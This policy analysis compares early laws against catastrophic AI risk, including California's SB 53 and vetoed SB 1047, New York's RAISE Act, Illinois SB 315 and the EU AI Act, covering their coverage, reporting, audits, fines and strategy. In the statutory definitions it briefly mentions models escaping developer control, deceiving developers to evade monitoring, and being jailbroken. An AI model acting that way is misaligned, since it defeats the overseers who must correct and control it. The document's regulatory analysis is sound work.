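# Early laws against catastrophic AI risk: useful first step, or too little, too late?

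## The laws in question and the three positions

Early laws against catastrophic AI risk aim to prevent mass casualties or comparably large harm from the most advanced AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each adopted one. Most require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the authorities, but let them decide whether to release their models.

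Disputes over these laws tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether a modest law reduces risk by itself. The second is whether it makes a stronger law more likely while a stronger law can still work. A modest law here means one that requires disclosure, reporting or audits but gives no one the power to stop a model. A stronger law lets someone forbid or halt the training or release of a dangerous model, or make the developer wait for approval.

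The answers can differ. A legislator may think that requiring companies to publish safety plans changes almost nothing about how they build their models, and still vote for the requirement because it gives the state an office that deals with AI, a collection of incident reports, and some experience regulating the industry. Another may accept that the incident reports will prevent one or two accidents, but vote against the law because they fear that colleagues who have passed one AI law will feel they have dealt with the problem.

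There is some reason to doubt a large direct effect. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described the transparency that California's bill required as something his company "actually already does". A rule that a company already follows does not change its current behavior, though it may stop the company from backsliding later. Bores, who sponsored New York's law in the state assembly, makes roughly this argument for it in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. If one company tests a model for six months and its rival tests for three, the rival launches first and takes customers, so the careful company cuts its own testing next time. A legal minimum would prevent this. However, Bores was defending a version that also forbade companies to release models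 that their own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous. New York's current law lacks that prohibition, so only part of his argument applies to it.

### The vocabulary of the laws

The three state laws cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them, a rough measure of a model's scale. This is counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. The laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, and a large frontier developer as a company that develops such models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that there are about five to eight of them.

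Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in California's law, SB 53, than in ordinary speech. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, limits the term to a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The harm must also come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

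Suppose a small group without a chemist wants to make a nerve agent. A frontier model guides them through the synthesis as an expert would, correcting their mistakes, and they release the agent in a railway station, killing or seriously injuring sixty people. Under SB 53, a foreseeable and material risk of that outcome is a catastrophic risk. The definition would not cover the case if the model had only repeated information already in a chemistry textbook. It also excludes harm that builds up over thousands of separate small incidents, however large the total.

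SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of event, called critical safety incidents, to the state. Three involve harm that has already happened: someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters and people are hurt or killed, a developer loses control of a model with the same result, or a catastrophic risk comes to pass. The fourth can occur before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In a frontier AI framework, a large developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The company writes the framework itself and must then follow it.

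### How California arrived at a modest law

California first considered a stronger law, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to put safety protocols and a full shutdown capability in place before training a covered model, and to submit to annual outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, adds that SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models. That prohibition makes it a stronger law in the sense above.

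Senator Scott Wiener thought he was introducing an ordinary technology bill. In an interview on a law podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025, *Scaling Laws*), he recalled three months of near silence afterwards, followed by an uproar on social media and then large amendments to meet the objections of people who publish their models openly. He said that both supporters and opponents came to describe a much bigger bill than the one he had written. The state Senate still passed the final text by 29 votes to 9, his office reported in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

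Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He then commissioned a group of academics to report on what the state should do.

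While the group worked, Wiener reintroduced the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, as a new bill, SB 53. After the experts published their final report in June 2025, he added disclosure and incident reporting requirements based on its recommendations, then narrowed the bill again. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded some of the concessions to opponents, including dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law that "didn't fly" and SB 53 as a transparency law.

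Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies at least as well to SB 53. The law he signed also singles out models by the scale of their training, and it adds a revenue test that exempts smaller firms from most of the duties. The legislature acknowledged this gap in the text, finding that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The two bills differ mostly in the burden they place on developers, and a disclosure rule that targets the wrong models harms the industry less than a ban that does so.

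New York went through something similar in a single year. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which included the ban on unsafe releases that Bores had defended. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rewrite copied almost word for word from SB 53. The sponsors won back some stricter terms, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), but the ban was removed.

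The early laws, with their dates, are these:

- California's SB 53: signed on 29 September 2025, in effect since 1 January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act: signed on 19 December 2025, with 1 January 2027 as the date on which Eden, a lawyer writing for the firm BurgherGray, expected it to take effect.
- Illinois' SB 315, the third of the state laws.
- The EU AI Act: in force since 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models, have applied since August 2025.

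### A first step, too little and too late, or the wrong step

The people who wrote the state laws defend them as a beginning. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Bores told City & State that New York had shown SB 53 to be "not the ceiling on AI safety" but "merely a first step". In IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, he says the law lays a foundation for "greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action in years to come". Much of the argument rests on learning, and Brookings similarly describes California's disclosures as building up the evidence that future regulation will need.

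Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November 2026, campaigned on going further. According to *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), federal transparency rules "must build on California's SB 53", but "transparency is not enough". The platform also calls for a federal body to oversee AI safety. So the first-step position, at least as Wiener and Bores hold it, does not require believing that SB 53 is adequate.

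Others think the same laws do too little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that, with no inspector to check what companies publish, compliance would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Some want a pause or a ban, and reporting requirements amount to neither. In a November 2026 post quoted in Twitchy's *AI Regulation Is Not the Cornerstone of Scott Wiener's Career* (2026), a hostile piece on a conservative site, Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Democrats to begin with "a pause on advanced AI development" and "a ban on artificial superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

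The separate charge that the laws come too late depends on facts about the technology. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall the copies, so a law passed after a dangerous release can govern only later models. Capabilities also grow while legislatures deliberate. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. If AI systems come to do the research that produces more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement), the time between the first clear warning and the danger itself could be shorter than a legislative session.

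Critics who think the laws are premature or misdirected disagree about the remedy. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, granted that SB 53 made some thoughtful allowances for startups. But he objected to "regulating how the technology is developed" at all, which he said would slow innovation and entrench the largest firms (quoted in Lima-Strong 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). He wanted the federal government to lead.

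Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, also wants federal rules for frontier AI, for a different reason. In the conversation that Frazier and colleagues published, he accepted that California had the legal power to pass SB 53, and he did not object to states regulating data centres or the use of AI in hiring. But he thought Congress should settle how companies may build frontier models, because their choices affect people in Minnesota as much as people in California. Wiener replied that he would prefer a federal law too. He was not waiting for one, since Congress had still not passed a data privacy or net neutrality law.

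The call for patience responds to what policy writers call the evidence dilemma. Legislating before the evidence is in may lock in bad rules, but waiting for it may leave society exposed. People can move between these positions or hold parts of two at once. In his veto message, Newsom refused to wait for a catastrophe but also rejected a bill that lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. By September 2026, when he signed two further California bills on AI auditing, he was calling for "robust, national regulations", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

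### The same provisions, a different strategy

The "first step" and "too little, too late" positions are closer than they sound. In November 2026, shortly after his election, Wiener gave an interview about a new report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Many readers had taken the report as evidence that recursive self-improvement had begun at Anthropic. "We need to slow this down," he said, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He backed a strong federal regulator, testing and audit requirements, and a mandatory kill switch, all of which a campaigner who thinks SB 53 nearly worthless could also support.

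Two people can therefore agree on every provision of both the existing law and the law they want, and still disagree about whether voting for the modest law now is good strategy. One expects the modest law to make the next one easier to pass, and the other expects it to use up the public attention and political will that the next one needs. They may also disagree about how many years remain in which a stronger law could be effective. Both disagreements are about facts, even if the facts are hard to establish.

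The positions differ most sharply when Congress considers a national standard. In February 2026 Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued the opposite three months earlier. The effect of such a standard would depend largely on how it treated state law. Under floor preemption, a federal statute voids only weaker state laws, so a national SB 53 would leave New York free to restore its ban on unsafe releases. Under ceiling preemption, the federal statute also voids stricter laws, so no state could go further. Wiener opposes broad preemption and told Frazier and Rozenshtein that a watered-down federal law that also overrode the states would be a problem.

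Supporters of the first-step position have also set a deadline for it. When the RAISE Act became law, Bores spoke of "seizing this narrow window" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). If the window is narrow, a first step is worth much less unless the second comes soon. Wiener said in the November interview that he had hoped Congress would act decisively before the end of 2026, but that this did not appear to be happening.

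## What the laws require and what they leave out

None of the three state laws lets officials block the release of a finished model. The European Union's rules do, as did SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed.

### The provisions side by side

The legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. Hochul signed its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. SB 315 is the first state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

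| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Over 10^26 FLOPs and $100M training cost; some costly fine-tuned models | Over 10^26 FLOPs; most duties only above $500M revenue | Over 10^26 FLOPs and $100M compute cost; some distilled models | As SB 53, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | As SB 53 | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOPs |
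| **Duty to publish** | Redacted safety protocol | Framework; report with each new model | Redacted safety protocol | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus redacted audit report | Summary of training content; safety documentation goes to regulators |
| **Duty to follow own framework** | Yes | Yes | Must implement its protocol | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Act itself requires risk mitigation |
| **Outside audit** | Yearly | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | None, but the Commission can evaluate a model |
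| **Incident deadline** | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
| **Power to stop a model** | Release ban; court order | None | Release ban; court order | None | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of training compute cost; 30% for repeats | $1M per violation | $10M; $30M for repeats | $1M; $3M for repeats | $1M; $3M for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15M, whichever is higher |
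| **Start date** | Never | 1 January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

The state laws share most of their wording because New York and Illinois adopted California's definitions almost unchanged. The EU's rules presume systemic risk at a tenth of the states' computing threshold, and the Commission can add models that fall below even that level. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills, the EU Act and voluntary company frameworks up to June 2026. It warns that disagreements over definitions and scope can look minor but have been serious obstacles in the past.

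Smaller frontier developers, those with revenue of $500 million or less, must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a short report with each new model. That report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must add their risk assessments. The main penalty clause in each of the three state laws also applies only to large developers. A small company that hid an incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under these clauses.

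The reporting deadlines also start at different moments. In California, the 15 days run from the discovery of a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours run from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's deadline runs from that same point or from when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company still investigating a suspicious event could have to report it to New York well before it has to report it to California.

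All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. Instead, officials must give the legislature a yearly summary with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. Legislators who want to learn from the reports before drafting stronger laws will therefore get their first official summary a year after SB 53 took effect.

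California's statute also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The legislature would then have to act to make any change. The computing thresholds could become outdated in the meantime, and this report discusses evidence on that question later.

### What became of New York's release ban

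The original RAISE Act barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

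The ban covered more than releasing a model, because the bill defined deployment to include using a model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and compliance with other laws. A company that kept a dangerous model to itself but used it to write software would still have been deploying it. Under the amended act, only making a model available to third parties counts as deployment.

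Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in the law firm DWT's analysis *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Mondaq, the amendment cleared its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It repealed and replaced the whole article that contained the ban, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The original text was to take effect ninety days after becoming law, so on a literal count the ban was in force for about a week in March before the amendment removed it.

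Hochul had a point that the bill was too vague. It didn't define how much risk was unreasonable, and a developer deciding whether to release a model would have had no earlier AI cases to consult. But courts routinely apply reasonableness standards to doctors and carmakers, and legislators could have answered her complaint by defining the threshold. Instead, the new text requires a company to document how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and lets the company decide how much risk is too much.

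The amendments removed other provisions along with the ban. The original bill covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The amended act has no such rule, so it doesn't cover a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is. The amendments also dropped a requirement that developers keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests, and the attorney general's right to see a company's safety protocol on request with only the redactions that federal law required.

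The list of reportable incidents also shrank. Under the first version, a company had to report the theft of a model's parameters if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The same rule applied to a critical failure of the company's controls and to a model acting without a user's request. Under the amended version, theft counts only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe. The legislature kept one category that can apply before any harm occurs, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 later tested the same definition in California.

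New York did gain some things in the exchange. Large developers must now send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, which the original bill did not require. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the filing rules, receive the reports and write regulations, and the companies must pay its running costs. DWT points out that California's agency has no comparable rulemaking power, and that the New York department has led in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Under the act, the office may consider additional reporting requirements, such as having companies report what they learned after an incident.

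That could make New York's law stricter over time without another vote. The office probably could not bring back the ban, since it may only make rules that implement the act, and nothing in the act now forbids a release. The amended act also no longer includes the power to seek an injunction. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists injunctions among the amended act's remedies, but the enforcement clause Hochul signed provides only for civil penalties.

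### Releasing a model that can help make a biological weapon

Suppose it is February 2028, the surviving laws have all taken full effect, and a company with several billion dollars in revenue has just finished a frontier model. The company's tests show the model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon, including steps that no public source explains. The safeguards meant to block such requests often fail. The company hasn't yet let anyone outside use the model, but it wants to release it next week.

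SB 1047 would have forbidden the release if it created an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable mass casualties. California's attorney general could have asked a court to block the release. The bill's shutdown and audit requirements would already have applied to the company.

The original RAISE Act would also have forbidden the release, but the company could have contested this because someone else would be building the weapon. The bill held a developer responsible for another person's act only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or safeguards could have prevented it. The company's test results would make it hard to deny that misuse was foreseeable. Whether it was probable is less clear, so the company's lawyers would presumably have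 focused on that requirement.

New York's attorney general would also have needed to find out about a problem in time to seek an injunction. The original bill required the company to record its test results and keep them for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years, but not to send them to anyone before release. An injunction would therefore have depended on a leak, a worried employee or an alarming passage in a published document.

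SB 53 treats the same facts very differently. The test result is not a critical safety incident, since nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer, so the 15-day deadline never starts. The summaries that go to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, not from what customers might do with them. The company can wait until the day of release to publish its report on the model, so California might first learn of the danger from that report. The report must summarise the risk assessment and its results, but the company may redact details to protect public safety.

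Whether the release is lawful in California then depends on what the company has promised in its own framework. If it promised to withhold any model with this capability until its safeguards work, the release breaks that promise and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If it promised only that senior executives would weigh the risks and benefits, they can do that and release the model anyway. The company could also change the framework first. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, and does not specify which version binds the company in the meantime.

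An employee who works on these risks could warn the attorney general before the release, and SB 53 would protect them from retaliation. The attorney general could pass the warning on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and could sue for a penalty if the company broke the statute. But SB 53 gives none of them the power to block the release, though a determined prosecutor might find grounds for an injunction in another law.

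New York's amended act has almost the same effect. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. That wording resembles a licensing rule, but the statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contact people and contains no information about the model's safety. The act gives officials no ground for rejecting it because a model is dangerous. A company that failed to file would owe $1,000 for each day of delay, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

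Illinois has the same filing rule and also requires an auditor. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, must have access to unredacted versions of its published documents, and must report any material departure from the statute's requirements. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own procedures, but is not asked to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. If the company broke its own framework by releasing the model, the auditor should catch it, though possibly months later, since the audit is annual. If the framework allowed the release, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

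In the EU, the company's own framework matters less. Article 55 of the AI Act directly requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, so releasing this model with failing safeguards would probably break the law whatever the company had promised. The company would not need approval before release, but the European Commission could evaluate the model and, under Article 93, demand better safeguards or have the company restrict, withdraw or recall it. The EU's rules are therefore a stronger law by the definition given earlier.

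The Commission's power covers only the European market, so the company could go on selling the model in the United States. A recall would also work only if the company still controlled access to the model. It could cut off access within hours if it ran the model on its own servers, but if it had published the trained parameters, it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

### Fines in proportion

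For a company with a revenue run rate of $65 billion a year, or about $124,000 a minute, California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 8 minutes of revenue. The $3 million that New York and Illinois can charge for a repeat violation equals about 24 minutes. Each day of the $1,000-a-day fine for failing to file a disclosure statement equals roughly half a second.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would equal about 11 days of revenue. At the same rate of revenue, that is nearly $2 billion, about 650 times New York's highest single fine.

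However, the EU bases its fines on turnover, meaning a company's actual revenue in the preceding financial year. Companies usually calculate a run rate by multiplying the revenue of a recent month or quarter up to a full year. For a company growing quickly, turnover can be far lower than the run rate, so the largest fine the Commission could impose might be well below $2 billion. It would still equal about 11 days of the preceding year's revenue.

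The state fines take a larger share of revenue from the smallest companies they apply to. For a developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 17 and a half hours of revenue and $3 million is a little over two days. Prosecutors can seek a separate fine for each violation, and the laws do not explain how to count violations. But even a hundred violations at California's maximum would cost the company with $65 billion in annual revenue less than 14 hours of revenue.

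The larger fines in the two stricter American bills would not, alone, have been much more of a threat to a company of that size. The $10 million and $30 million fines in the original RAISE Act equal about 81 minutes and four hours of its revenue. SB 1047 tied its maximum fine to the cost of the computing power used in training, so a first violation could have cost $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train. But the bill reserved those penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court order not to release the model would have cost the company far more than any of these fines, because it would have stopped the sales.

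Companies have reasons besides fines to obey a law. A lawsuit by a state attorney general over biological weapons would alarm customers and investors, and a company might spend heavily to avoid one. This threat best deters violations that become public. It does much less to deter a model release that complies with every rule, which is the more worrying possibility for biological weapons.

### Criticisms of the text, and the replies

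Americans for Responsible Innovation supports its objection to the lack of inspections by citing the report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report states that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gives the example of the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. It calls for independent verification of companies' claims. SB 53 does not require this, though Illinois has since adopted audits.

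Defenders of SB 53 can point out that the law punishes companies for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with a framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects a company that tested carefully but turned out to be wrong. New York's original bill also covered misleading omissions, but it applied only to companies that misled knowingly. The amended version dropped both the coverage of omissions and the knowledge requirement.

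SB 53 does more than ban retaliation against whistleblowers. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can also block the retaliation while the case continues. These provisions help answer the complaint about verification, because the people who test for dangerous capabilities are most likely to know when a published summary is false.

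The laws protect only some whistleblowers, and only in some states. The special protections in California's SB 53 cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found an alarming result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Illinois protects the same group but lacks SB 53's rule on the burden of proof. Gluck notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

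Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and face no penalty. This seems slightly overstated. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a prosecutor could argue that a company that says it does nothing has no such protocols. But a thin framework would probably pass, because the law requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards without requiring them to be adequate.

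The usual reply is that a framework binds the company once it is published. This is an important change from the earlier voluntary commitments, which a company could break without legal consequences. But it also gives lawyers a reason to make promises vague. A prosecutor can enforce "We will not release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen above this level", but would find it much harder to prove a breach of "We will take appropriate measures". A company that makes the specific promise therefore takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. New York requires a description "in detail", which may help a little.

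Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against ten principles. It finds that the law partly aligns with three (security, transparency and cooperation), is vague on five, and does not address the other two. The five include safety, because SB 53 has no release ban, and accountability, because it requires no audit. The analysis concludes that the law provides only a "disclosure of intentions", while the ten principles call for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

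The scores deserve less than full weight. SB 53 scores zero only on explainability and on data stewardship, which includes intellectual property rights in training data. A law against mass-casualty accidents can reasonably leave copyright to other statutes. The phrase "disclosure of intentions" also understates what the law requires, since large developers must publish the results of their risk assessments and follow the framework they announced. The findings on safety and accountability are more convincing, because the biological weapons case depends on those gaps. Stanford Law School adds that SB 1047 would have scored higher on both, and on governance, because it created a dedicated board.

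Americans for Responsible Innovation also complains that a national version of SB 53 would be hard to update. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend the law, but Congress may take years to revise a statute even when nearly everyone agrees on the change. The group therefore wants a federal agency with authority to adjust which models and incidents the law covers. New York's new office has some of that flexibility over reporting, so New York's act would be a better template for Congress on this point.

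The second is that SB 53 has no emergency procedure. If California learned that a model already on the market was about to contribute to a catastrophe, officials could pass the report to other agencies and the federal government, but the statute would not let them order the developer to shut the model down. Nor does it directly require the developer to reduce the risk, though a developer that had promised to do so in its framework would have to keep that promise or risk the fine. The usual replies about honesty, binding frameworks and whistleblowers don't answer this objection, because all three could work perfectly without stopping the model from running.

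## Arguments for and against accepting a modest law first

A legislator can know about all these gaps and still vote for the bill, because the choice is between the bill and whatever happens if it fails. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, defended New York's original RAISE Act on this ground. Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, was answering Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, three writers he admired. All three thought AI might cause mass deaths and wanted a law aimed at that danger, but they opposed the bills of that kind that legislatures were considering.

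Frazier complained that the RAISE Act's fines were the wrong size, that New York's attorney general lacked resources, that words such as "unreasonable" were ambiguous, and that there might be too few auditors. Salib did not really dispute this, but replied that such complaints would count against almost any law, since every statute contains vague terms and every regulator has limited resources. A critic who rejects a bill on these grounds should describe a better one and give some reason to expect Congress to offer it. Salib thought the average AI bill was "horrible", so a federal replacement would probably be worse than RAISE. He also doubted that one would come soon, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules, and he called four years "an eternity" in AI.

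He was also not very worried that state laws would conflict, because a first state law has nothing to conflict with, other states could copy it, and Congress could still override the states if bad laws multiplied.

Some of this has held up well, since New York and Illinois did copy another state's law. But they copied California's rather than the stricter text Salib was defending, so his verdict that RAISE was "a pretty good bill" does not automatically apply to the amended act.

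Salib also said little about whether passing one bill changes the chances of the next. The question mattered little for the original RAISE Act, which was already a stronger law, but it matters a great deal for a disclosure law. *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* was posted on LessWrong, a forum with many discussions of AI risk. It assumed that neither law would do much alone, and asked whether the laws were symbolic, useful at the margin, or necessary groundwork, like a law against murder, which achieves little without police.

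### How a modest law could lead to a stronger one

The best-developed argument for passing a modest law first is that it produces evidence for writing later ones. Companies know far more about their models than officials do. If a law makes companies publish risk assessments and report accidents, officials can check the companies' claims and tell legislators what they have learned, and legislators can aim the next law at dangers they understand. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, called this approach "trust but verify".

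*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on the same basis. It argues that the law eases the evidence dilemma by producing some of the evidence that policymakers lack. It calls the law "a critical first step" but says it should not be "the final chapter". Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so this defence comes partly from someone who helped to design the approach.

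Verification is the weakest step, because SB 53 gives California no inspectors and requires no audits, which limits the state's ability to check what companies tell it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had already noted that the final bill set a much higher bar for reportable incidents than earlier drafts did. The higher bar saves companies work but could leave governments less able to prevent later harm.

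A sceptic would add that companies choose their own tests and wording, so the state may receive mostly reassurances. Published reassurances still have some use, because if a company publishes an assessment that a model is safe and the model then causes an accident, the sponsor of the next bill can cite a documented failure.

Later bills should show whether the argument is right. If their sponsors rely on leaks and news stories rather than on facts that only the filings revealed, the reporting duties will have contributed little. Early signs suggest that they will rely on news stories. Newsom convened a new expert panel in 2026 after highly publicised cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), while the state's first summary of the incident reports is not due until January 2027.

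One reply to the LessWrong question was that the laws establish frontier models, identified by large training runs, as what the government should regulate, and catastrophic risk as what it should prevent. A later legislature can then attach a heavier duty to the same terms. A release ban might need only one sentence: "No large frontier developer may deploy a frontier model that poses a catastrophic risk." Companies would already have paid lawyers to work out what each term means. Other states could adopt the sentence too, since many wait for someone else to set a precedent, as Singer and Phillips-Robins observe.

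This works only if the law's definitions still cover the dangerous models when the heavier duty takes effect. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below SB 53's computing threshold. US government tests had found those models far more vulnerable than comparable American ones to hijacking and to jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final law dropped that power. A release ban that relied on old definitions could therefore fail to cover the most dangerous model.

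A threshold is a number, so changing it should be easier than persuading a legislature to regulate frontier models in the first place. Illinois kept California's definitions and added audits, as one would expect if shared definitions make later laws easier to write. The argument would be weaker if sponsors of stronger bills repeatedly had to replace the old definitions.

The third possibility is that a modest law builds the agencies and auditors a stronger law would need. The person who gave that LessWrong reply had described this process in 2024, in *What is SB 1047 for?*:

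1. Researchers develop tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or deceiving people.
2. For a while the tests show that new models are not capable enough to be dangerous. Eventually one is, and the government asks the company how it knows the model is safe.
3. The company offers a plan, which is probably poor. Government experts explain what is wrong with it, and development stops until companies have better plans.
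4. Researchers invent a harder kind of test, which can show that a capable model is nonetheless safe, and legislators write it into law.

The author expected the first kind of test to be laborious but feasible, and the second to require scientific breakthroughs. The author also thought the third step would need "additional political work", because amendments to SB 1047 had by then weakened the attorney general's power to stop a model before it caused harm.

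SB 53 provides even less of this machinery. It creates no expert board, and developers do not have to send the state their test results before a release, so no official can ask the question in the second step. It does give an existing agency, the California Office of Emergency Services, a reason to hire people who understand the reports it receives. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined that office. But a law that helps train experts does not necessarily keep them in government. One of Chen's co-authors has gone to Anthropic, and Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI.

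Auditors' independence is a problem. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Miles Kodama, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum about a draft of SB 53 that still required audits, thought large enough fines for negligent or dishonest auditors would solve this, but that the draft's $10,000 maximum was too low. Newsom's 2026 panel suggested that the state should license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies.

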